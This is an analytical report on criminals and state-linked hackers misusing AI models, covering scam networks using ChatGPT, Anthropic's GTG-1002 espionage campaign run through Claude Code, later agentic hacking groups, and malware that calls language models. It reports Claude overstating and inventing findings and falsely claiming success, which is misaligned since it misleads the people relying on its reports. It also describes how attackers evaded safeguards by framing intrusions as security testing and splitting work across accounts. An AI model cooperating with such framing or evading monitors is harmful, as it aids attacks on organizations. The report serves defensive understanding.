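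In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men. Its operators, very likely in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis", which they targeted at men with interests such as golf and yachts. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which offered a choice of women and relationships and then sent the target to Telegram. There, people using ChatGPT wrote some of the messages, and software that called OpenAI's models through the API wrote others.

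Once the target trusted the receptionist, a human "mentor" took over. The mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pushed the victim through a series of "tasks", each requiring a larger payment. Finally, the scammers invented fees to take the victim's remaining money. They therefore used automation mostly at the start, when there were many targets and little money at stake, and people took over as the payments grew.

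The scammers also used ChatGPT for administrative work. They generated daily reports that assigned each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in the final extraction. Some asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as scammer. OpenAI does not say what first drew its attention, but the fraud was much easier to recognize from these requests than from a flirtatious greeting. Most of the evidence about its scale also came from these requests and suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify those figures because they came from the scammers.

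The operators of the fake law firms, described in the same OpenAI report, targeted people who had already lost money to a scam. They posed as lawyers from at least six invented firms, claimed they could recover the losses, and demanded fees and deposits in advance. They used ChatGPT to produce fake bar association cards and draft messages, but most often to translate conversations on private messaging apps. Unlike a forged membership card, which is suspicious by itself, a single translated message could be quite ordinary. OpenAI mentions no API customer or chatbot in this case.

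Scammers also used AI mainly for translation in many of the cases in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025), a case study of networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. One Cambodian group texted Americans invitations to WhatsApp groups about investment. Newcomers saw a conversation among half a dozen accounts, one posing as an expert and the others as investors. The scammers had written all the parts and translated the conversation from Chinese all at once, so what looked like a busy group to the victim could appear in OpenAI's records as one translation. An OpenAI investigator happened to receive one of the texts and saw the conversation as a victim would.

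Another Cambodian operation came closer to what the Claude personas did. Its workers pasted in messages apparently received from targets and asked ChatGPT to continue the conversation as an invented investment expert. ChatGPT wrote the replies, but a person copied the text between it and the target. The Myanmar centre also used ChatGPT to make schedules and assign desks and dormitory places, and the Nigerian operators asked it how to advertise to wealthy people in Latin America.

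Scammers worked this way before October 2025 and continued to do so after the dating-app network had shown an alternative. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes Cambodian accounts that used ChatGPT in February 2025 to translate and generate short comments. In a job scam that OpenAI (2025) exposed in June, the work was also mostly translation. In August 2026, *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (Bîzgă, 2026) described a criminal group that used ChatGPT for fake personas, translation, promotion and administration. OpenAI placed that group in or around Poipet, Cambodia, and found content suggesting that some of its workers were victims of trafficking. If so, the cheap labour that insiders described to Gressel and colleagues may still be slowing the move to automation.

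### Three scam checks for every scam

Potential victims use these models too. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. For each scam operation in that case study, OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT help someone recognize the scam.

OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* estimates that people send around 15 million messages a month to check for scams. This is good evidence that many people turn to a chatbot when a message worries them. The meaning of the ratio is less clear, because the newsletter compares three people protecting themselves with one attempt by a scammer, whereas an event recap by OpenAI compares interactions with attempts. The choice of unit matters a lot because one scammer can make thousands of attempts.

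If both sides of the ratio are messages, fifteen million checks a month would correspond to about five million messages from scammers, or more, since OpenAI wrote "up to" three times. At its April pace, the dating-app network alone would reach five million messages in a month. Adding one such network to the scammers' side would halve the ratio, from 3 to 1.5. OpenAI's estimate refers to ChatGPT, so it may leave out calls made through the API.

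The ratio can count only the scammers' misuse that OpenAI recognizes, and romance scams are especially easy to miss. If many go unnoticed, the true ratio is lower. The ratio also does not measure harm. Three people may check a suspicious text message and lose nothing, while a fourth loses their savings to a scammer who used ChatGPT to translate the conversation. Finally, the ratio does not show how often ChatGPT gives the wrong answer to people who check a message.

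A scam check also depends on the person becoming suspicious, and the dating apps' video calls and invented visitors helped to prevent that. But a user who did ask for advice could explain that the app had promised real people and charged coins to keep talking to them. A developer reading the personas' messages would not have that information.

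## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

A group of hackers that Anthropic labels GTG-1002 used Claude Code to break into organizations and steal data. Like the studio behind the dating apps, the group left decisions to software. The studio didn't approve the messages its software sent to people, but GTG-1002's operators kept reviewing the results and deciding whether to continue.

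Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating it. It disclosed the case on 13 November in a report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a web post with the same title. The group targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed, and Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. VentureBeat puts the number at four, but its article also attributes phrases to Anthropic's report that don't appear there, so that figure is uncertain.

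Anthropic attributes the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, described some of the evidence under oath at a December 2025 hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said the group hid its origin behind a sophisticated network, its targets matched known Chinese interests, and its operators followed Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, also mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups, but said he could not reveal everything.

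Working hours alone are weak evidence, because other countries share the time zone and a careful group could imitate them. The infrastructure overlaps are probably stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published them. According to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*, China's foreign ministry replied that Anthropic had made its accusation without evidence and that China opposes hacking.

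MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of hacking methods, also lists the campaign as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*. That entry cites Anthropic's report, so it doesn't independently confirm the attribution. The campaign description reproduced in Glexia's *C0062* is slightly more cautious, referring to a "likely China nexus".

### From a target's name to a stolen database

Before Claude examined any target, human operators built a software framework that gave it tasks, connected it to hacking tools and tracked the results. Klein told CyberScoop that building this framework was the most difficult and labour-intensive part of the operation. Most of the tools were open-source programs that security testers also use. The framework divided each intrusion into small tasks for separate instances of Claude, and the operators presented the work to Claude as legitimate defensive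 security testing.

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, an operator entered a target and started the framework. People chose the target, with little input from Claude.

Claude then carried out reconnaissance, finding out what systems each target had and where they might be weak. It worked on several targets at once and kept their records separate. In one of the successful intrusions, it also mapped the internal network and identified the most valuable databases. Klein said that Claude sent the operator a list of its findings, and that a person reviewed the list before Claude went on to test the systems.

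In the third phase, Claude looked for a weakness it could use to get in. It researched the weakness, wrote code to exploit it, checked that the code worked and summarized the results. An operator read the summary and decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. In the example Anthropic gives, Claude spent one to four hours on this stage and the operator two to ten minutes. Claude checked the code by trying it against the target's systems, so the target was already under attack to some extent before anyone approved the break-in.

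Once inside, Claude collected credentials, such as usernames and passwords, and tried them on other systems to see which ones they opened. Spreading between systems this way is called lateral movement. According to Anthropic's overview, people authorized the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, but according to its description of this phase, they reviewed the credentials and authorized access only to particularly sensitive systems. That would have left Claude free to move among the others without approval.

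Claude had the most freedom in the fifth phase, when it collected data. At one technology company, it searched databases, extracted their contents, looked for proprietary information and sorted the material by its value to an intelligence service. An operator then approved the final selection. In Anthropic's example of this phase, Claude works for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes, and Claude downloads the complete results before the operator's review. If the download went to a machine the group controlled, the victim had already lost the data by the time the operator approved what to keep.

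Documentation, listed as the last phase, ran throughout the campaign and needed no human input. Claude recorded the systems, credentials and data it found, so that another operator could take over or the same one could resume after a break. Anthropic has evidence suggesting that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

### Four to six decisions

Anthropic estimates in the web post that people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The full report names three: whether to move from reconnaissance to a break-in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take and keep. Adding the choice of target and the approval for sensitive systems makes five. In Anthropic's diagram of the attack, CyberScoop counted at least four steps at which a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to work.

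The phrase "per hacking campaign" is easy to misread. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, Lee wrote that people intervened four to six times "during the entire campaign". But Anthropic's full report also uses "campaign" for the work against a single target. If each of the 30 targets needed four to six decisions, the operators made 120 to 180 in total. The real number was probably lower, because many attempts must have failed before yielding any credentials or data to decide about.

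Even 180 decisions would not have required many people. At ten minutes per decision, one operator could review a step for all 30 targets in five hours. This fits Graham's preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. Klein gave CyberScoop the same number and said Anthropic didn't call the campaign fully automatic because it still needed an operator.

The working hours that Anthropic used as evidence of Chinese involvement also suggest how much the campaign depended on people. Klein said that the group mostly operated from nine to six and took weekends off. An agent that can work for six hours without supervision can keep running after the office closes, so if operators had often approved a long task and gone home, the logs should show a good deal of activity in the evening. The pattern Klein described suggests that Claude was often idle until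 an operator returned.

It is less clear whether the operators needed all of these decision points or simply wanted them. Graham listed them among the campaign's limitations and testified that the models "still requested approval" before moving on. But the operators designed the framework, and a spy agency might want a person to decide whether to break into a foreign ministry even if the software didn't need one. The operators could remove any stops they had added by preference, but they would have to keep those they needed because of Claude's mistakes until they had a more reliable model.

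### What the 80 to 90 percent measures

The most quoted figure from the case is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but Anthropic has described that work in several ways. In the full report, Anthropic applied the figure to "all tactical work", the technical steps of the intrusions, and put the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In the web post, it applied the figure to the campaign. Graham applied it to the campaign's tasks in his written testimony.

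These measures can give very different results. A two-minute approval and a four-hour search for weaknesses might each count as one task, but the search takes 120 times as long. The operator's share of the time in Anthropic's two examples ranges from about 1 percent (two minutes against four hours) to 14 percent (ten minutes against one hour). Most of that range is below Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20 percent for the human share, so the estimate is probably based on something other than time or includes human work besides these reviews.

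Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of activity in its logs. The logs contain the calls to Claude but not everything the operators did elsewhere, such as testing a password by hand or discussing a target with a superior. Anthropic also describes the humans' role as starting campaigns and authorizing steps, which suggests that the estimate excludes the work of building the framework. The figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate of how much of the technical work Claude did after the framework was ready.

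An agent's share of the work also doesn't measure its share of the control. If the shop's agent writes all 400 product descriptions and a manager spends ten minutes choosing which to publish, the manager still controls what appears on the website. Similarly, GTG-1002's operators chose the targets and could stop an intrusion before the break-in. They would have had the same powers if the agent had done 99 percent of the work under the same rules.

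The operators' control had limits. Between decision points, Claude chose which systems to examine and which credentials to try, and the operators relied on Claude's summaries to make their decisions. A person who spends two minutes reviewing a recommendation after four hours of Claude's work may do little more than agree with it. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how often the operators rejected a recommendation, which would measure their control better than how often Claude asked for approval.

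Descriptions of the case differ partly because some emphasize how much of the work the AI did and others how much control people kept. In the web post, Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". The House committee called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" when it invited witnesses to the December hearing in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations considered it the start of a new era but noted that the attack was not entirely autonomous, because people had monitored the agents. The last two descriptions fit the evidence better, because the campaign could not pass certain points without a person and so depended substantially on human intervention, however brief.

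### Invented findings

According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham said it also claimed to have succeeded when it had not.

The operators therefore had to check the results, which reduced the time they saved. Some checks are easy to automate, since a program can test a password by trying it. Checking whether a document is secret or valuable is harder, and a spy agency that acts on a wrong answer may waste far more time than it saved.

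This makes Anthropic's figures for the operators' time look a little optimistic. In his written testimony, Graham said that people had to validate all claimed results carefully, but two to ten minutes is not long for checking up to four hours of technical work. The times may cover only the approval, with the checking done separately, or the operators may have checked less than they should have. Anthropic doesn't give the rate of false findings, so it isn't possible to tell how much of Claude's 80 to 90 percent was useful.

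Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They matter less when the attacker has many targets and loses little when an attempt fails. A group that tries 30 organizations and gets into four can tolerate many false leads, as long as someone recognizes the real ones.

### How Anthropic noticed

Anthropic writes in the full report that the attack went on long enough to trigger detection. Graham said at the hearing that Anthropic runs several automated checks, including classifiers for hacking and rules that search for known patterns, and that one of them prompted staff to investigate immediately. He didn't identify the check or explain what had set it off. The investigation began within two weeks of the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm.

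Representative Seth Magaziner asked why it had taken that long. Graham answered that the group had concealed where its traffic came from, lied to the model about the purpose of the work and split the attack into pieces that looked harmless on their own. In his written testimony, he also said the group had spread these pieces over many accounts. Klein told VentureBeat, "Only in aggregate did the attack pattern emerge." A reviewer who read one call, or even everything from one account, might have mistaken the activity for an ordinary security test.

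Two weeks is quick for an espionage investigation but slow compared with the attack. In Anthropic's two timed examples, Claude takes three to ten hours in total to find a way in and extract a database. Even with reconnaissance and some waiting for approvals, the group could have completed an intrusion within a few days. Detection probably limited the number of victims and how long the group could use Claude, but it came too late for the organizations already breached.

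The speed of the calls was another sign of automation, though Anthropic initially overstated it. Its web post originally said "thousands of requests per second". A correction dated 14 November, the day after publication, changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". At two requests a second, 5,000 requests take about 42 minutes, whereas at the original rate they could take one second. The full report gives the rate as "multiple operations per second" and lists no corrections.

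Lee's article on the December hearing repeated the mistaken figure of "thousands of requests per second" after it had been corrected, and used it to argue that attacks now move too fast for people to coordinate a defence. He also described the targets as American, although Graham's testimony refers to foreign governments and global companies. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) misdates the disruption to November 2025, when the company published the case, instead of September.

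At the corrected rate, GTG-1002's calls were not unusually fast for software. The dating-app network kept up roughly the same pace for two weeks. The pace rules out a person typing every request, but a simple script that follows a fixed list can send calls just as quickly. Anthropic goes further in the full report, arguing that the pace "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance".

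Other parts of the logs are better evidence that Claude was working as an agent. Its later tasks depended on what it had discovered earlier, so they could not have come from a fixed list. Claude also took in far more data than it put out. A person asking for advice usually gets a long explanation, so this imbalance suggests that Claude was sifting through stolen material.

Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over the ten days, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for hacking and began building prototypes for detecting autonomous attacks early and methods for investigating operations spread over many accounts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic was developing ways to recognize long chains of steps carried out without a person, and cases in which the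 model chooses where to go next. It had also begun blocking some prohibited requests to its most capable models as they arrived. The paper doesn't report how often these measures succeed or how many legitimate security testers they affect.

### Missing evidence

The disclosure drew criticism within a day, much of it about what Anthropic had left out. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators that other defenders could search for. The Stack quoted a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

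Klein told CyberScoop in response that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that have agreements with it. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This helps the recipients, but a hospital or small manufacturer that didn't receive the indicators still can't check whether the group tried to break in. Independent researchers also can't test Anthropic's account. Anthropic publishes indicators for many other cases, so it could presumably have released some for this one, unless doing so would have exposed a victim or an investigation.

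The report also doesn't name any victims. The Debrief suggested that publishing victims' identities and detailed logs could help imitators and complicate law enforcement, and organizations that have lost data to spies often prefer to keep quiet. These are good reasons for discretion, but a named victim could have compared its own records with Anthropic's. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues added that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. This makes the intrusions sound more serious than the original report did, but outsiders still have nothing to check.

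Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the case but wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the results were. In his testimony, Graham only partly answered these questions. He repeated that the models frequently made things up and estimated that they replaced a ten-person team, but he gave no error rate and no comparison with a team using ordinary automated tools.

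### Anthropic's interest in the story

Some critics questioned the company's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the disclosure "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the case that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written in their favor.

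Anthropic had something to gain from the disclosure. The case made its model look capable of the work of ten hackers, and in the full report the company advises security teams to use AI for defence, which it sells. In his testimony, Graham used the case to support government testing of models, more sharing of threat information and limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Debrief observed that the disclosure also presented Anthropic as a responsible developer in future debates about regulation.

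Parts of the account are awkward for Anthropic. Its safeguards failed to stop a hostile state's hackers for up to two weeks, and Claude's output included made-up results. The day after publication, Klein stressed how much work people had done, which contradicted the most dramatic reading of the case. The correction to the request rate also made the attack seem less extraordinary. Anthropic would have had little reason to make all this public if it had invented the case for publicity. Exaggeration is harder to rule out, especially in figures such as the 80 to 90 percent, which Anthropic calculated from records that nobody else can inspect.

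Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would be safer using a private model than a closely monitored American one. She concluded that the hackers "did want to be seen", perhaps to send Washington a message. Graham offered a simpler explanation, that the group used an American model because it was better than the alternatives. His explanation also supports Anthropic's case for chip controls, but it is more plausible than Saade's, given the group's efforts to hide its traffic and divide its work among many accounts.

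### Familiar methods, new organization

Beaumont also objected that the techniques in the report were "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic had already written that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. The company says the novelty was in how the group combined them, with an agent carrying out one stage after another and using the results of each to plan the next.

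In June 2026, Anthropic tried to measure this distinction. Guru and colleagues compared the group with other accounts banned for hacking and gave it the maximum risk score of 100. Yet they found only 30 catalogued techniques in its activity, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors had each used. They concluded that the group's use of an agent to link the techniques explained the danger better than the number of techniques did.

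The count of 30 supports Beaumont's description of the methods as ordinary. The score of 100 reflects how seriously Anthropic takes the case, but it is weaker evidence for the company's side of the argument, because Anthropic designed the scale and included the attacker's profile and the damage done. A state-backed group that breached government agencies would rank high on such a scale even if people had done more of the work, so the score doesn't measure how much the agent added.

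Existing security products can detect many ordinary attack methods, but one operator can now use them against many organizations at once. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified alongside Graham, expected this to bring full-scale attacks to smaller organizations, which often depend on slow or manual defences.

Other sceptics doubted that Claude could have done what Anthropic described. heise online quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who didn't believe the attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Some evidence counts against this view. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. In December, Coates told Congress about a Stanford experiment in which an autonomous agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers at finding weaknesses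 in a live network. Anthropic later found that GTG-20006, a Russian-linked espionage group, had automated much of its work, from phishing to building infrastructure. These cases make Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 easier to believe, though they don't prove that Claude did the same for that group.

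## Cyber operations disclosed since, from scheduled agents to malware that calls a model

GTG-1002's operators approved a handful of steps for each target. In the other hacking operations Anthropic has disclosed, operators did anything from directing the whole attack to reading what agents had collected overnight. Google has found malware that calls a model on its own from the victim's computer or phone.

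### An extortion campaign with a person in charge

Anthropic disclosed GTG-2002 in August 2025, three months before the GTG-1002 case. In about a month, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal then threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000.

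Claude Code looked for ways in, gathered passwords and copied files. Because it is an agent, it made many calls between instructions, so the case counts as automated even though a person directed the operation throughout. Anthropic later named this human direction as the main difference from GTG-1002, whose operators stepped in much less often.

The extortionist followed every stage of the attack but still left Claude some of the most important decisions, ones that GTG-1002's operators kept for themselves. Claude helped decide which files to take, read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes.

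### Agents that kept a spy group's tools working

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group whose scheduled jobs renewed its stolen access, targeted more than 20 organizations. They included ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. That count is probably low, because Anthropic also reports that the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organizations. Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

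The group copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It took email from at least eight other organizations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on more than half a million companies, from a government technology authority in North Africa. Microsoft published a matching report on part of the campaign in July 2026.

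Agents did much of the maintenance. They checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware and, if so, reworked it until it was no longer detected. Other automated workflows set up phishing sites, sent the emails and watched for victims who had been deceived.

When a security company learns to recognize a piece of malware, the malware's owners normally lose time because a programmer has to rewrite it. Anthropic argues that agents shift this burden back to the defenders, "at least in theory". It doesn't disclose how long a rebuild took or how often the new version worked, so it isn't clear that the group stayed ahead of detection.

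The operators chose each target and directed the break-ins, in which Claude ran some of the commands on victims' systems. In the automated workflows, they mostly just refined the written instructions when needed. Anthropic cites this mixture both as an example of growing autonomy and as a case in the middle of its range.

### Thirteen agents on a timer

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, who targeted roughly fifty organizations. Two members were computing undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic calls their work espionage and says the material they collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it doesn't name a government sponsor.

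Thirteen agents collected documents on a schedule. They downloaded publicly accessible material, such as contract notices and other pages from US military and government websites, and followed personas on social media. A second pipeline summarized and scored the documents in the style of an intelligence report, then sent digests to a portal, so the operators only had to read the digests. Anthropic doesn't disclose how often the agents ran or how much they collected.

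The group also had agents searching security products for zero-days, flaws that the products' makers don't yet know about. The search ran around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The operators confirmed several flaws in one major security product in their own laboratory. Some of the possible zero-days may not be real, since Claude often invented findings for GTG-1002.

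Other agents looked for exposed systems at foreign government agencies and Chinese companies. A lead agent divided larger jobs among many others working in parallel. Saved records let the operators resume a campaign without explaining it to Claude again.

People took over when the agents found a promising way in, or when they already had a working password. The group broke into an education-technology company, took hundreds of megabytes of student data, and reached a retailer's live systems. It also obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

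It is unclear whether the operators or their agents retrieved the Southeast Asian records. Anthropic writes that the operators concentrated their hands-on work "exclusively on domestic China victims", though "exclusively" may be too strong. If it is accurate, agents must have retrieved the records with little or no direction, which would be a much more serious kind of autonomy than downloading contract notices.

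### Criminals with many victims at once

Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several operators it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. The operators used different tools but followed much the same plan.

One French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. This isn't evidence of automated use of Claude, because an ordinary program can do such a search and Anthropic doesn't describe any model calls in this part of the operation.

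Claude's role is clearer in the work done after a break-in. Another affiliate compromised a software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies. Agents did nearly all of this work. They probably ran unattended for at least part of the 34 hours, unless several operators worked in shifts.

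The affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also claimed, without independent confirmation, that they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. In one break-in, they started with a single stolen token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later.

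The operators typically gave Claude a general goal, such as getting data from a set of companies. Claude examined each system, wrote and ran scripts, summarized the results and tried again until it had finished. Very often, the operators may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. They still decided whether to sell the data, extort the victim or go after the victim's customers. One claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies he had also infiltrated and extorted.

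GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, began with hotel-booking and financial companies. The operator took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, either from the victim or from buyers. The operator then attacked roughly thirty companies in the AI industry in about four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, reusing an approach that had worked once and adjusting it slightly for each company. More than a dozen different attempts to reach the model failed, but the operator stole other companies' API keys along the way.

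The operator ran agents in two ways at the same time in this operation. In one, the operator defined what the agents could attack at each target, and the agents divided the work and reported back. In the other, agents tested live websites for weaknesses and exploited them without supervision. The operator chose which industry to target, what to take and what price to set, and the agents made most of the other decisions.

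Anthropic places both criminal operations at the autonomous end of its range, where agents worked on several victims in parallel for hours or days. It also includes in that group a French-speaking political hacker who, working alone, broke into at least 14 of 42 organizations connected with European politics.

### Malware that calls a model

Most malware contains all its code before it reaches a victim. In 2025, Google began to find malware that obtains some of its code from a language model while it runs. When a victim opens the program, it sends a request to the model through an API, using a key supplied by the author. The program then carries out the code or instruction that the model returns, and the author doesn't need to be online.

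If the malware infects a hundred machines, the developer receives calls from a hundred homes and offices under one key. An honest app with a hundred users could look much the same. The shared key is also a weakness for the malware's author, because disabling it can cut off every copy at once.

PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group identified in June 2025, called Gemini for new versions of its own code that antivirus products might not recognize. One variant was meant to do this every hour. But the developer had disabled an important part of the rewriting function and limited the number of calls, which supports Google's view that the malware was still a test.

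HONESTCUE, malware that Google found in September 2025, called Gemini to generate the code for its next stage, a small program that would download and run more malware. Programmers often ask for code that downloads and opens a file, and Google Threat Intelligence Group concedes that the request would be unlikely to look malicious without its context. The most useful evidence was that a single user had uploaded many slightly different versions of HONESTCUE to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, which suggested that one person or a small group was trying out an idea.

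In February 2026, the security company ESET discovered PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sent Gemini a description of the phone's screen and received the next tap or swipe in return. The malware carried it out, sent a description of the new screen, and repeated the process until Gemini confirmed that the task was complete. It therefore worked as an agent, with the small task of stopping the phone or its owner from closing the malicious app. The app's main purpose was to let a human operator watch and control the phone remotely.

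ESET and Google differ about how much the malware's use of AI matters. ESET describes the AI as a relatively minor part of the code, with a prompt that cannot be changed. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the goal was separate from the main prompt, and it believes the malware's author designed it to take on other tasks, though what the samples did fits ESET's description. Google also found that the operators could send the malware a new API key, so disabling the old one might not stop it for long.

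| Malware | Model it called | Purpose of the calls | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | Rewrite its own code | Experimental |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Write code for its next stage | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini | Choose taps on a phone's screen | No confirmed victims, but a probable distribution site |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen, through Hugging Face | Write commands for collecting documents | Used against Ukraine |
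| QUIETVAULT | AI tools on the victim's machine | Search for more passwords and keys | Used in attacks |

None of the three programs that called Gemini has a confirmed victim. ESET had not seen PROMPTSPY on any of its customers' devices, but it found traces of a website that had apparently distributed the app to people in Argentina under a bank's branding, so it could not rule out real attacks.

In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, use malware called PROMPTSTEAL in Ukraine. The program posed as an image generator while it requested commands from Qwen, a Chinese model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the files it collected to the hackers. This was the first time Google had seen malware call a language model in a live operation.

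QUIETVAULT's AI requests are even harder to distinguish from normal use. The malware stole programmers' login tokens, then used AI tools already installed on the infected computer to look for more secrets. If such a tool was signed in to the victim's account, the request would have reached the AI developer from a real customer's account and usual computer.

### Google's findings on agents in 2026

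In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that hackers were beginning to show interest in building AI agents. By May, it had analysed a suspected Chinese group that used agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security company. It had also seen APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether attacks on them worked.

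The September issue contained a faster case. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a criminal broke into an organization's cloud systems and assembled a group of agents there from a coding chatbot and some written instructions. The agents scanned for and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing problems along the way without an operator. According to a passage of Google's report quoted in SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, the attacker used the tools "to plan, build, and execute" the campaign in that time, so the six hours included preparation.

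SecurityWeek attributes the six-hour operation to TeamPCP, a group known for putting malicious code in open-source software, but SiliconANGLE treats TeamPCP as separate from the criminals who carried it out. SiliconANGLE is probably right, because it quotes Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, who mentioned those criminals and then described TeamPCP as a newer category of attacker.

Despite this case, Google said in September that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. One suspected Chinese espionage group had used Gemini to design a framework that would carry out the early stages of an intrusion by itself, but had only tried to build it by the time Google disabled the group's accounts.

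Google reported such a pipeline ten weeks later. According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), the November issue describes hackers who automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". The evidence came from a server its owner had left exposed to the internet. The server hosted agents, connected to several models, that could use a newly published software fix to build an attack on systems that did not yet have the fix, and then launch it.

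The server also held data stolen from victims, but it contained other hacking tools too, so the data doesn't prove that the agents had succeeded. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and a comment in Russian described the project as a pilot. Google's finding is stronger evidence that someone had connected all the steps from a published fix to an attack than it is of what the agents had achieved.

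Attackers more commonly downloaded ready-made agents. Google saw both criminals and suspected Chinese spies use open-source frameworks built for security testing. ARTEX drew the most attention. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted it, 1,608 of them still live and publicly accessible. These are installations, not attacks, and some may belong to genuine security testers. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organizations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors.

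Markovic also gives Google's figures for flaws in general. Disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, and zero-day exploits reached 22 in August, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025. These numbers cover all attackers, so they don't show how much agents contributed. There are also many AI-written exploits that don't work, a problem similar to one GTG-1002's operators had.

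### How far Google and Anthropic agree

Anthropic and Google agree on most points. Both found spies and ordinary criminals using AI agents, and both list PentAGI, a free security-testing framework, among the attackers' tools. Anthropic found no entirely new technique in any of its hacking cases, and Google wrote in November that the mechanics of intrusions had stayed the same while their speed and scale had changed.

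Anthropic and Google seem to disagree about timing. Anthropic's September report covers operations the company had disrupted by August, including GTG-50020's agents, which exploited live websites without supervision. In the same month, Google had seen nothing fully autonomous in real attacks.

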